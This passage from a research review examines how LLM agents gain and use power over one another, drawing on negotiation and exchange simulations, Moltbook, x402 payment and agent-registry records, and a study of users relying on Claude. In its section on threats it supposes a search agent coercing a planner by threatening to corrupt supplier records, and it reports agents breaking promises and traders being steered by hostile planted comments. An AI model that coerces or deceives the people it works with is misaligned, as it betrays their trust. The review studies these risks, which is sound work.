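The weaker models' failure had little to do with arithmetic. When Borah asked GPT-4o-mini separately what amount would be sustainable, it answered all 50 questions correctly. Six models also had to choose between a quick gain and a larger long-term one, and each got at least 92% of these questions right. In the runs where the pool survived to the end, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share in the final round, when they no longer had to preserve the pool for later rounds.

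Borah measured how agents used power by the resources they took, but that power didn't come from a network. The other three agents had no alternative to the king, and they couldn't talk, punish the king or leave. The experiment still shows that an agent's gains are an unreliable sign of its power. Kings run by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had the same power, but the whole group earned an average of 42 under GPT-4o-mini and 953 under GPT-4o.

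### Bargaining when one side is in a hurry

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared how LLM agents bargain with a precise theory of how much an advantage should be worth. They ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sides had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Neither could trade with anyone else, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

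The advantage in this case was patience. The instructions gave each side a discount factor $\delta$, the fraction of a deal's value that survives each round of delay. With $\delta = 0.9$ a side loses 10% per round, and with $\delta = 0.4$ it loses 60%, so it should accept worse terms to finish sooner. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's classic model, where neither side has secrets, a buyer who makes the first offer gets the share

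$$\frac{1 - \delta_S}{1 - \delta_B\,\delta_S},$$

where $\delta_B$ and $\delta_S$ are the buyer's and the seller's discount factors. An impatient buyer ($\delta_B = 0.4$) facing a patient seller ($\delta_S = 0.9$) should get $0.1/0.64$, or about 16%. Liang and Xu's own benchmark also allows for the fact that only the buyer knows how much demand there is, and for cases where the seller starts.

| | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share with LLM agents |
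| --- | --- | --- |
| Impatient buyer, patient seller | about 13% | 40.2% |
| Patient buyer, impatient seller | about 91% | 70.9% |

The agents responded in the predicted direction, but the results differed by about 31 points between the two cases instead of the predicted 78, and stayed closer to an even split. Cook and colleagues' human participants had also taken less than their positions allowed.

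The model an agent ran on also mattered. When both sides used the same model, buyers got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In negotiations between the three developers' best models, Alibaba's kept only 27% of the gains as a seller. Two agents in the same position could therefore get very different terms, and a dependence map could not predict this without information about the models.

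Some agents even conceded more than they stood to lose. An agent that can walk away without losing anything has no reason to accept a loss, but 19% of the negotiations between the weakest models ended in a deal that was expected to lose money for at least one side, compared with none for the best models. How much an agent depends on others limits what they can extract from it only if the agent can tell when a deal is bad for it.

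Patience is also a different kind of advantage from the one in an exchange network. It resembles one of Emerson's two conditions, how badly an agent wants something. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the other, the availability of alternatives, which makes B strong and C weak in the line of five.

### Trade among equals

The sociologist George Homans described social life as exchanges in which people repeat what has brought them rewards. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, tested his ideas on three agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent received 15 units of its own resource every round. A single unit was worth 1, but a set of all three resources was worth 9, so the agents had reason to trade. They negotiated, then decided at the same time what to hand over, and could break their promises. Each experiment lasted ten rounds,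 and the researchers repeated it five times.

The agents were more willing to trade for what they needed, accepting 70% of proposals when the resource on offer was scarce for them and 23% when they already had plenty. This is some of the most direct evidence that LLM agents respond to Emerson's first condition, although the study tested a different theory.

The agents also traded less with partners that had let them down. Trade fell by 33% after small breaches and by 97% after the largest. But the researchers had partly built in this reaction by giving each agent "affinity" scores for the others, which were designed to fall after unfair exchanges.

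The experiment measured trades and responses to need. Because all three agents had equally good positions, it couldn't show whether an agent with a better position would have demanded more.

### The missing replication

The obvious test is to repeat the classic exchange-network experiments with LLM agents. No such replication seems to have been published, though a search could have missed one.

This experiment would be fairly easy to run. In the usual human version, as *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2010) describes it, participants know little more than who their neighbours are and what each possible deal is worth, and they negotiate for several rounds on a fixed network. Researchers could put LLM agents in the line of five, with the same limit of one deal per round. If B and D got much more than half of the points in their deals, that would show that LLM agents use the advantage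 of having captive neighbours. The tendency towards even splits in Liang and Xu's study suggests that the agents might use only part of this advantage.

Two variations would be especially informative. One would let B and D make several deals at once, to check whether C then gets the best terms, as one would expect for agents that can be copied. The other would disguise the task as an ordinary business problem, because language models have probably read about the original experiments and might reproduce the results from memory.

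### What remains undecided

The simulations measured different things, and in each of them the researchers had already fixed something that affects who ends up with power:

| Study | What the researchers measured | What the rules fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and Krishnamurthy | Links and communication | How often agents see each type |
| Venkatesh and Cui | Activity | Who can talk to whom |
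| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Payoffs and exploitation | The gain from joining, the lock-in and the departures |
| Bansal and colleagues | Accepted offers | How agents search, make offers and pay |
| Borah | Resources taken | Who chooses last and how much it can take |
| Liang and Xu | Division of the gains | Patience, and the lack of other partners |
| Wang and colleagues | Trades and broken promises | Which resource each agent receives |

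Fixed rules are useful for finding causes. Borah could attribute the collapses to the king's extra power because little else had changed. But fixed rules make it hard to tell whether agents would create the same inequality themselves. An LLM agent that could set its own rules might refuse a five-round lock-in or publish a list of exploitative centres.

Several of the studies used only five random seeds. The 200 periods in the delegation study come from ten runs, and what happens in one period affects the next, so they provide much less evidence than 200 separate trials would. Even if all five matched pairs had pointed in the same direction, chance alone would produce that result one time in 16. In Borah's experiment, the models always chose their most likely answer, and some lasted exactly the same number of rounds in all five runs, so repeating those runs added little information.

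Most of the groups were also small and short-lived, and the agents dealt only with each other. The results therefore can't show whether people would come to need AI agents, or whether a dependence would last once someone noticed it and looked for alternatives. Newer models have since overtaken most of those tested, though not GPT-6 Luna and Sol. The tested models behaved very differently from each other, so it is risky to assume that their successors would behave as they did.

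Whether the other agents need the central ones would be the easiest question to settle. Researchers could let a network like Zhang and Krishnamurthy's form, delete the five most central agents, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting five agents at random. They could measure both losses immediately and again after the remaining agents have had time to form new links. If accuracy dropped sharply after the central agents were deleted and then recovered, the others had come to rely on them but could replace them. A lasting drop would be evidence that the network depended on these few agents.

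## What do records of real agent networks show?

Agents on the open internet leave public records, and in 2026 researchers began to study records from a social platform, a payment system and registries of agents. These records cover far more agents than any simulation, and no experimenter set the rules to suit a research question. But they mostly show who was active and who paid whom, so researchers have to infer whether one agent needs another.

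### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, while people mostly watch.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The Gini coefficient of their activity was 0.839, so a small minority wrote most of the messages. Attention was also uneven. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, collected posts on 2 February and found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all interactions. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts over the first twelve days, but 0.992 for upvotes.

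These figures leave out accounts that never posted or commented. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, while the studies saw only thousands of agents. If $n$ of $N$ accounts are active and have a Gini coefficient of $G$ among themselves, the coefficient for all the accounts is

$$G_{\text{all}} = 1 - \frac{n}{N}(1 - G).$$

Adding one silent account for every active one would raise Holtz's Gini coefficient from 0.839 to 0.92 without any change in behaviour. Gini coefficients from different platforms are therefore comparable only if researchers treat silent accounts the same way.

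The agents that write the most don't always get the most attention. In *MoltGraph* (2026), Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu followed the site for 30 days. The most active agent wrote 1,009 posts and 1,624 comments. Another agent wrote only three posts, which drew 3,191 comments.

The studies also covered different periods and drew their networks differently:

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | What links two agents |
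| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | One replied to the other |
| Hou and Ji | Up to 2 February | 17,417 | One replied to the other |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 | One commented on the other's post, or both posted in the same submolt |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 28 January–26 February | 11,874 | Both joined the same burst of activity |

These choices can change the results a lot. Holtz found that about 20% of reply links ran in both directions, while Price and colleagues found about 1%. But Price and colleagues had only direct comments on posts, at most 100 per post, so they could not see agents answering each other further down a thread. The samples also have large gaps. MoltGraph contains 101,500 comments from 30 days, fewer than Holtz collected from the first three and a half days.

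### What betweenness measures

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the top 1% of agents held 45.76% of the network's betweenness but only 12.34% of its links. Betweenness is a centrality score for how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. If $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between agents $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of these that pass through agent $i$, then

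$$B_i = \sum_{s<t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}},$$

where the sum covers all pairs that don't include $i$.

In the line of five from the bargaining experiments, A-B-C-D-E, the central agent C lies between four pairs of agents (A and D, A and E, B and D, B and E). B and D each lie between three pairs, and A and E lie between none. C has 40% of the betweenness but only 25% of the link ends, yet its bargaining position was weak. High betweenness is more likely to bring power where something valuable has to pass through the central agent, such as a message that can't reach its destination any other way.

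In MoltGraph, Mukherjee and colleagues linked two agents if they had joined the same burst, in which at least five agents commented or voted on the same item within about ten minutes. High betweenness in this network shows that an agent joined bursts that otherwise had few participants in common, but it doesn't show that the agent could keep the others apart. If X and Y joined one burst, and Y and Z joined another, Y lies on the path from X to Z, but nothing has travelled along it. X and Z can also read each other's posts without Y, because the site is public.

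Bursts also create many links, because each agent in a burst is linked to every other. A burst of nine agents, about the average size for posts, produces 36 links even if none of them replied to each other.

### What would an agent lose if a hub vanished?

Most agents on Moltbook would probably lose little if one of its hubs disappeared. Agents that commented on the hub's posts could comment on other posts instead. According to Holtz, 93.5% of comments got no reply, which means few commenters would lose replies. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and these would be especially easy to replace.

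It is hard to draw firmer conclusions without knowing what the agents wanted. Hou and Ji point out that people designed and prompted the agents, and call Moltbook a hybrid human-AI system. Price and colleagues add that public records can't show whether an agent acted on its own or a person told it what to write. Moltbook's checks on who ran an account were also weak, so some "agents" may have been people.

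The number of independent hubs is also unclear. Mukherjee and colleagues list the same account on the social network X beside all ten of the agents whose posts drew the most discussion. They don't explain this, and it may be an error in the data. If one person did control all ten, a map of agents would still show them as separate hubs.

The records could support a rough removal test. Researchers could find hubs that suddenly went quiet and compare those hubs' regular commenters with similar agents whose favourite hubs stayed active. None of the four studies did this.

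Agents on Moltbook may depend most on the site itself, because an agent that loses access can't post there at all, whichever other agents remain. But none of these networks includes the site as a node. Moderators might also have some power if they can remove posts or exclude agents. None of the ten agents that moderated the most submolts appears by name among the ten whose posts drew the most discussion, so monitoring only attention would have missed them.

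### Finding out who paid

Payments might be better evidence of need than comments, because the paying agent gives up money. The x402 system lets programs pay automatically on the web. Suppose the search agent S1 requests a price list. The seller's server returns a payment request with the price. S1 then signs an authorisation to transfer the money, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. A third party, called a facilitator, submits the authorisation to a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays the transaction fee.

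In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth \$44.1 million in total, on the blockchain Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

Ling and colleagues identified each payer as the account that had signed the payment's authorisation, and checked that the money had left the same account. This gave 491,587 payers. They did not use the sender listed in the ledger because that is the facilitator, and counting senders would have given only 129 payers. To exclude other payments that use the same kind of authorisation, they counted only those submitted by known facilitators.

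An account is still not necessarily an independent agent, because one operator can create thousands. The researchers therefore grouped accounts that had received their money from the same specific source, or whose addresses shared an unusual pattern that was very unlikely to arise by chance. They then sorted the payments:

| Type | What happened | Share of payments | Share of value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
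| Fictitious | An account paid itself, or the money circulated in a completely closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | 29.09% |

### A star with no customers

The hub that received the most payments had 337 accounts paying it. A single funder had given each of these accounts \$40 or \$50. They made 31.6 million payments to the hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. The ledger contains no evidence that the payers bought anything they would miss if the hub disappeared. Yet on a map with an arrow from each payer to the recipient, the hub would look like a seller with 337 loyal customers.

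Manufacturing activity this way costs very little. The hub took in \$415,765 and returned all but \$6,917, while facilitators paid the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about \$356,000. Public rankings order services by the number of payments they complete, so operators have a reason to inflate the count. An even simpler way to do so is for an account to pay itself. Three accounts together did this about 27 million times in November 2025, producing a fifth of all the payments in the study, and then stopped within two seconds of each other.

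Most of the large groups had this star shape, with many payers around one hub and few links between stars. A real shop and its customers also form a star, so the shape alone doesn't prove that the activity is fake. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the money reaches someone outside the operator's control.

Internal payments are harder to judge than fictitious ones. A company that manages accounts for its customers might move money between them to record real purchases. Some of the unattributed payments may also have been between parties whose links the researchers couldn't detect. They conclude that the genuine independent economy was worth between \$187,861, the amount that unlinked payers sent to advertised services, and \$20.3 million, the total they could not prove fictitious. That range is too wide to show how much agents bought from each other.

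Payments also look far more concentrated when accounts are grouped by operator. The 112 most active paying accounts made half of the payments, but after grouping, the top three operators account for half. This is mostly because a few operators were paying themselves, so it is not evidence that other agents depended on them.

### A fee as a test of need

The facilitators may be a better place to look for dependence, since a payer needs one of them to submit each payment. The largest handled 63.54% of payments. Nine of the addresses that submitted payments had almost identical shares, between 3.24% and 3.26% each. Ling and colleagues conclude that a single operator was dividing its traffic evenly among them. If so, the nine are not competing alternatives, because a payer refused by that operator would lose access to all of them at once.

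On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator began charging a fee for each payment. The number of daily payments fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the study. Of everything in these records, this comes closest to a test of power, because the facilitator made a demand and the ledger shows how users reacted.

If the fee caused this drop, the payers who cut back had little need for the service. But some operators shut down their groups of accounts around the same time, and the researchers couldn't separate the two causes. An operator that pays itself to inflate a count also has a reason to stop when each payment costs money. Genuine customers might have accepted the fee without this showing in the total. A better test would follow only payers with no link to the seller and check whether they paid the fee, switched to another facilitator or stopped buying.

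### A second count

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured x402 on Base again that summer. They found 11.64 million payments in 30 days, averaging 5.5 cents, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They describe this as an active market.

Their count confirms that x402 still carried a lot of traffic. It doesn't show that the buyers and sellers were independent, because they counted every account that received a payment as a seller and did not group accounts by operator. Ling and colleagues had found only 811 different recipients behind the 25,163 services advertised for Base in x402's main catalogue in June, and only 249 of those recipients had ever earned \$10 or more. Some genuine sellers may not advertise there, but the 84,314 accounts may still represent far fewer businesses.

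Daily activity patterns may help identify genuine demand. Ling and colleagues found that accounts paying for advertised services tended to follow a daily rhythm, while accounts in the fictitious and internal groups were active almost evenly around the clock. The rhythm may reflect the waking hours of the people the agents work for. This is only a clue, because some operators' accounts also had a daily rhythm, and a useful agent can run all night.

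### Registered agents that offer nothing

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries that help an agent identify an unfamiliar agent before paying it. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. A reputation registry stores ratings from others. The standard also provides for a third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed one when researchers first studied the system.

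Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registrations, but few of these agents had a valid file that listed even one service:

| Blockchain | Registrations | With a valid file and a listed service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% |

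In total, about 12,000 agents, or 7% of those registered, had declared a service. Declaring a service doesn't show that anyone used it.

Ownership figures are also hard to interpret. On Ethereum, the top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the registered agents, but some accounts belong to platforms that register agents for others. One such account on Base received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership looked very even, with a Gini coefficient of 0.133. But among the agents there with a usable description, 85.2% had text from one of two templates. Many of these agents may come from the same source despite belonging to different accounts.

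Jin and colleagues' data support a similar conclusion about services. Of the 386,665 identities they counted on 26 blockchains in August, 20,922 (about 5%) listed a service that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. But the two studies can't be combined to measure growth. Jin and colleagues counted about 10,000 fewer identities on Base than Xiong and colleagues had found in May. They took their totals from a public registry service, whereas Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations from the blockchains themselves.

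### Ratings and believed dependence

Ratings can affect whom agents believe they need. Falcone and Castelfranchi described discrediting a rival as one way to make others dependent, and the reputation registry makes this cheap. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single extreme rating can move an agent's average to almost any value. Submitting a rating on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent.

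At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Xiong and colleagues also flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated because their accounts were first funded from a shared source. Some of these reviewers may have acted independently, since Ling and colleagues warn that shared funding doesn't prove shared control. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether false ratings changed which agents others chose, so the registries show an opportunity to create believed dependence, but not how often anyone succeeded.

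### People who rely on an assistant

None of these records shows whether people are coming to need AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, they had language models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns.

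The researchers mainly wanted to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They treated "reliance and dependency" as one of four factors that might increase this risk. They rated it moderate if a user struggled to function without the assistant and severe if the user could not function without it, as in "I can't get through my day without you".

Severe reliance appeared in about one in 2,500 conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Sharma and colleagues analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about one in 390 of the sample. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about reaching their message limit, or dismissed help from therapists and relatives as inadequate. In about a quarter of these conversations, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

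These signs match both of Emerson's conditions, a strong need and few alternatives. But they mostly show how much people believe they depend on Claude. People might cope with an outage better or worse than their statements suggest.

This study is especially likely to miss the second kind of person. The researchers first filtered out conversations with little relevance to their question, such as purely technical ones. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so a programmer who could no longer work without Claude would probably not appear among the cases of reliance. The researchers also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need that skill to understand their situation or act on their values. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how much people's work depends on AI.

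The rates also don't show how many people are affected, because the researchers couldn't link conversations by the same user. Suppose one user in 1,000 is severely reliant and has 50 conversations a week, while everyone else has five. If all the reliant users' conversations revealed their reliance, about one conversation in 100 would show it, ten times the share of users who are reliant. But a reliant user who asks a short question may show no sign of reliance.

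Mistakes by the rating model also matter more for rare cases. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts mixing up moderate and severe as agreement. If the model wrongly rated one in 5,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up half of the conversations rated severe.

In a separate sample of conversations that users chose to rate, signs of possible disempowerment and the factors linked to it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving feedback. The results cover only one assistant, and people may use others differently.

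Where the reliance is real, Claude may not be the one that gains power from it. Anthropic sets the message limits that worried some users, and it could change or withdraw Claude.

### From use to need

Each of these records supports a narrower claim than its size might suggest:

| Record | What it can support | What would help to show need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moltbook | Who posts and who gets attention | What regular commenters do when a hub goes quiet |
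| x402 | Which accounts paid, and a minimum for fictitious payments | What independent buyers do when a seller closes or raises its price |
| ERC-8004 | Who registered and which services they list | Whether clients use the services and could replace them |
| Claude conversations | What users reveal about their reliance | How users manage during an outage |

The payment records are the most useful because researchers can follow the same account before and after a change. If an independent buyer moves to another seller within minutes of a closure, it had an alternative. If it stops buying, it may have had nowhere else to go, or it may not have wanted the service much. A price rise can help separate these cases. A buyer that stays and pays twice as much probably needed the service and had no good alternative, and the extra payment directly measures what the seller could make it give up.

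## When would a dependence map give a false alarm or miss real power?

A dependence map can mislead someone looking for power even if every arrow on it is correct. It gives a false alarm when an agent that others need can't or won't exploit their need, and it misses power that comes from something other than need. Adding information or changing the test can address many of these problems, but some of that information is hard to get.

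### The tool and its owner

If the payment agent M is a simple script that can't refuse a valid request, the four arrows pointing to it identify the wrong holder of power. Moving the arrows to whoever controls the script, in this case the company, would fix this.

This works less well if M is an LLM agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which lets an AI agent choose how to reach the user's goal. Suppose the company tells M to pay suppliers on time but doesn't have enough money to pay all of them this week. The company set the goal, but M decides which suppliers wait. A supplier that is short of cash depends on M's decision, and a map that moved every arrow to the company would not show that dependence.

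*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects the view that such agents are mere tools, because they make countless decisions that no person considered or approved. Those decisions are a good reason to keep M on the map, but they don't show that M could resist its owner. Employees also make many decisions that a manager never sees but could overrule.

Legal responsibility doesn't settle where an arrow should point either, because an owner can be responsible for a system that it doesn't really control. Reed and colleagues describe an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. An analyst would do better to ask who could stop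 the service tomorrow, and whether the owner could reverse M's decisions before they did any harm.

### Specialisation that helps everyone

Suppose two agents, F and E, each buy furniture and electronics for their own office. Working alone, each makes purchases worth 6 a day. They then specialise, with F searching for furniture for both offices and E searching for electronics, and share the results. Each office's purchases are now worth 10 a day. If E disappeared, F would manage only 5, because it has lost touch with the electronics sellers. E would also drop to 5 without F, because it has lost touch with the furniture sellers.

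A removal test shows each agent's dependence on the other rising from 0 to 5, although both are better off by 4. The increase has two parts:

$$10 - 5 = (10 - 6) + (6 - 5).$$

F's dependence on E includes both what F gains from working with E and the ability F has lost to manage alone. Only the lost ability would leave F worse off than it was at the start if the partnership ended, so a monitor should record what agents can do alone before they specialise.

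Each agent could demand more from the other than before, so the map is accurate here, but neither has what Emerson called a power advantage. A better warning sign is one side becoming easier to replace than the other. If a new furniture agent could keep E's purchases at 9, E's dependence on F would fall to 1 while F's dependence on E stayed at 5.

This could happen even if furniture made up most of what both offices buy. A baseball team may value its pitcher more than its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and Emerson thinks scarcity is decisive. A map that weighted arrows by volume of work would get this wrong because volume doesn't measure scarcity.

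### Threats and stolen access

In the earlier removal test, a purchase was worth 9 to the planner P with the search agent S1 and 8.5 without it, so P's dependence on S1 was only 0.5. Suppose S1 can also edit the supplier records, and could corrupt them enough to reduce the purchase's value to 2. S1 could then threaten P with a loss of 7, fourteen times the measured dependence.

Emerson thought that dependence covered most known forms of power, so he would probably not see this as a counterexample. If dependence is read broadly, P depends on S1 to leave the records alone, just as it depends on M to pay. The theory can therefore cover threats, but the removal test misses them because removing S1 removes the threat along with the service. An agent that only blackmailed P would get a negative score, since P would be better off without it.

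The remedy is to compare an agent's help with the worst it could do:

$$\text{Exposure} = V_P(\text{S1 helps}) - V_P(\text{S1 does its worst}) = 9 - 2 = 7.$$

One drawback of mapping exposure is that almost every agent in a team that shares files could do serious damage, so the map might have arrows between nearly all of them. The map would also go out of date as soon as anyone gained new access, as with the stolen administrator's password described earlier.

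### Persuasion without need

Persuasion is harder to fit into the theory. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which LLM agents and random traders traded a single asset. The LLM agents saw a signal of the asset's true value. In one condition, they also received eight comments every round, all claiming that this signal was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure.

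When the comments were neutral, all the LLM agents' orders pushed the price towards the true value. When the comments were hostile and only LLM agents were trading, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap between the price and the true value reached five to seven times the baseline.

The traders didn't need these comments and would have done better without them. A removal test would therefore give the commentators a negative score, although they could move the whole market. The traders may have depended on their news feed as a whole because they couldn't tell which parts to trust, but that doesn't identify who had the power, since no trader needed any particular commentator. Altering the messages and watching how the traders respond, as described earlier for prices, would reveal this influence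 better than any dependence map.

The experiment tested an extreme case, with unanimous comments and explicit instructions, and ran each condition only three times. An agent with several sources that disagree may be harder to mislead.

### Two search agents, one model

P needs M and at least one of the search agents. If S1 and S2 both run on the same language model, X, neither can work without it, so P's full requirement is

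$$M \wedge \big((S1 \wedge X) \vee (S2 \wedge X)\big) = M \wedge X \wedge (S1 \vee S2).$$

X is as vital to P as M is. A map that shows only agents leaves X out and makes P look safe because P has two sources of offers. But the provider of X could stop all purchases by withdrawing the model.

Even if the provider never does this, the two agents may fail together. If each fails with probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both fail is

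$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$, the probability that both agents fail is 1% if the failures are independent, 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5, and 10% if the agents always fail together, in which case the second agent adds no protection.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation near one for agents that share a base model. It concludes that a bank should plan for all of them to fail at once and should not count having many agents as diversification. This conclusion is right for an outage, but probably too pessimistic for errors of judgement when agents use different tools or data.

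*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 agents that build investment portfolios by different methods. Ordinary programs do the calculations, so the calculations differ even if all the agents share a language model. Shared errors are a greater danger when the language model judges the results, because they could turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". The paper suggests running the system again with a mixture of models to see how well it performs.

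### Would a second provider help?

A second provider protects P if the first withdraws its model or raises its price. It may do much less to stop both search agents from making the same mistake. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and subtracted the part of each decision that the gap between the price and the true value could explain. They then compared the remaining behaviour in each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs behaved more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

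With only 21 pairs, and each model in six of them, a real effect of the provider could have gone unnoticed. But the overall similarity was large. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and $\rho$ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average of $N$ models is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimated $\sigma^2$ at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half the variance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that models from different developers may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways.

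Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. When the LLM traders had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew. A map that flagged every group of similar agents would therefore raise some false alarms.

An outside monitor may not know which model an agent runs on, and looking for similar answers is an unreliable way to find out. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, studied the related problem of many AI reports that may come from the same evidence. When the true ancestry of the reports changed fourfold, the number of groups found by a method for removing duplicates changed by only 0.04. Independent sources can also produce nearly identical reports, for example because they are all correct. A monitor therefore needs records of where each agent's model and data came from.

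### Model and cloud providers

If many companies rely on the same provider, the problem extends far beyond one purchasing team. Reed and colleagues treat the concentration of cloud and model providers as a systemic risk, meaning a risk to the whole financial system. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) includes this concentration as a variable in a model of markets with AI agents. In the model, systemic risk rises disproportionately when agents' autonomy and their reliance on common suppliers grow faster than supervisors' ability to see and control what the agents do. Gong's data on how share prices react to AI announcements do not test this prediction.

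*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. It adds that most application developers keep a backup with another provider, so one provider's failure wouldn't stop every application. This is a good argument against treating market share as a measure of dependence. But a backup that works for one company might not work if thousands switched to it at once.

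Britain has started to supervise such suppliers. Its finance ministry, the Treasury, can designate a company whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once as a "critical third party", which makes the legal criterion a kind of removal test. The first four were Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the three bodies that supervise them. The Treasury raised the total to nine in November, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

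A parliamentary committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. None of the nine designated companies is a specialist developer of AI models. Regulators supervise only particular services, not everything a designated company supplies.

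### One agent or seventeen?

Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. An analyst could count them as one agent or eighteen, and the choice can greatly change a concentration score.

Suppose a market has ten search agents, and each has two customers who need it and no other search agent. The table shows what happens if we merge agents that have the same owner. Besides the Gini coefficient, it gives the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration. This is the sum of the squares of each owner's share:

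| Who owns the ten agents | Owners | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten different owners | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One owner has five, five others have one each | 6 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Two owners have five each | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One owner has all ten | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Gini coefficient is always 0 when the agents are counted separately, whoever owns them. Merging agents that share an owner raises the coefficient when one owner has half the market. But it returns to 0 when one owner has the whole market, because there are no other owners to compare. The Herfindahl index avoids this problem, so it is the safer measure whenever agents might have common owners.

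Merging agents that share an owner can also be a mistake. A company might run one agent for buyers and another for sellers, and instruct them to bargain against each other. Agents with different owners might cooperate closely. Arbel and colleagues therefore distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which groups AI systems by shared goals.

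They explain thick identity with the twins Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. If both are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one. For a dependence map, the corresponding question is whether the suppliers S1 and S2 would refuse P together. If they would, P effectively has one supplier, even if S1 and S2 have different owners and run on different models.

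Emerson calls a coalition a "collective actor" when its members act as one towards somebody else. This suggests deciding separately for each relation whether to merge agents into one actor. S1 and S2 might act as one towards P while competing with each other for computing time. One could test whether they are acting together by asking S1 to beat S2's price, but S1 might refuse only because that price is already low.

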